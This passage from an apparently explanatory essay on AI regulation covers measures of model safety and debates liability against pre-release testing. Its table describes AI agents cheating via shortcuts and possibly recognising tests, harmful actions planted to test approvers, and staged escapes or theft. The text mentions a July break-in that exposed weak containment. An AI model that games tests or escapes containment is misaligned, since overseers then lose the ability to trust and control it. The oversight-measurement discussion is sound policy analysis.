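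| Cheating rate | Agents do private tasks that contain tempting shortcuts | The model may recognise the test |
| Approvers' catch rate | Testers plant harmful actions among ordinary ones | Planted actions may be too obvious |
| Time to detect an escape or theft | Hired attackers stage one without warning staff | Real attackers may be stealthier |
| Share of known incidents that the company reported first | The regulator compares company reports with those from outsiders | Some incidents go unnoticed by everyone |

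A regulator could set a pass mark for any of the first four. The last works better as a warning sign, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents and may look worse at first.

### When waiting for harm is unacceptable

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, wants regulation to concentrate on what AI does once deployed. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), he argues that no regulator can anticipate every task, tool and setting before release. He would keep testing as a baseline and add continuous independent assessment, with liability for demonstrable harm. Stoica co-founded the AI companies Arena and Databricks, so he has a stake in how AI is regulated, but his point about unpredictable uses is a good one.

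The objection is that some harms are too large to learn from. Liability works for bad driving because a crash does limited harm and other drivers can learn from it, but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. A clean record would not be reassuring either. If the risk of a catastrophe were 1% a year, a regulator waiting for evidence would have about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years. Bank supervisors have the same problem because recessions are rare, but a bank can raise new capital after one.

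This is a convincing argument against waiting for a catastrophe, but not against measuring smaller failures that might precede one. The July break-in exposed poor containment while doing far less harm than a disaster would. But nobody has established how well such failures predict catastrophes. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs isn't necessarily a tenth as likely to cause a disaster as one that cheats in 8%, and a very capable model that rarely cheats could be more dangerous than a weak one that often does.
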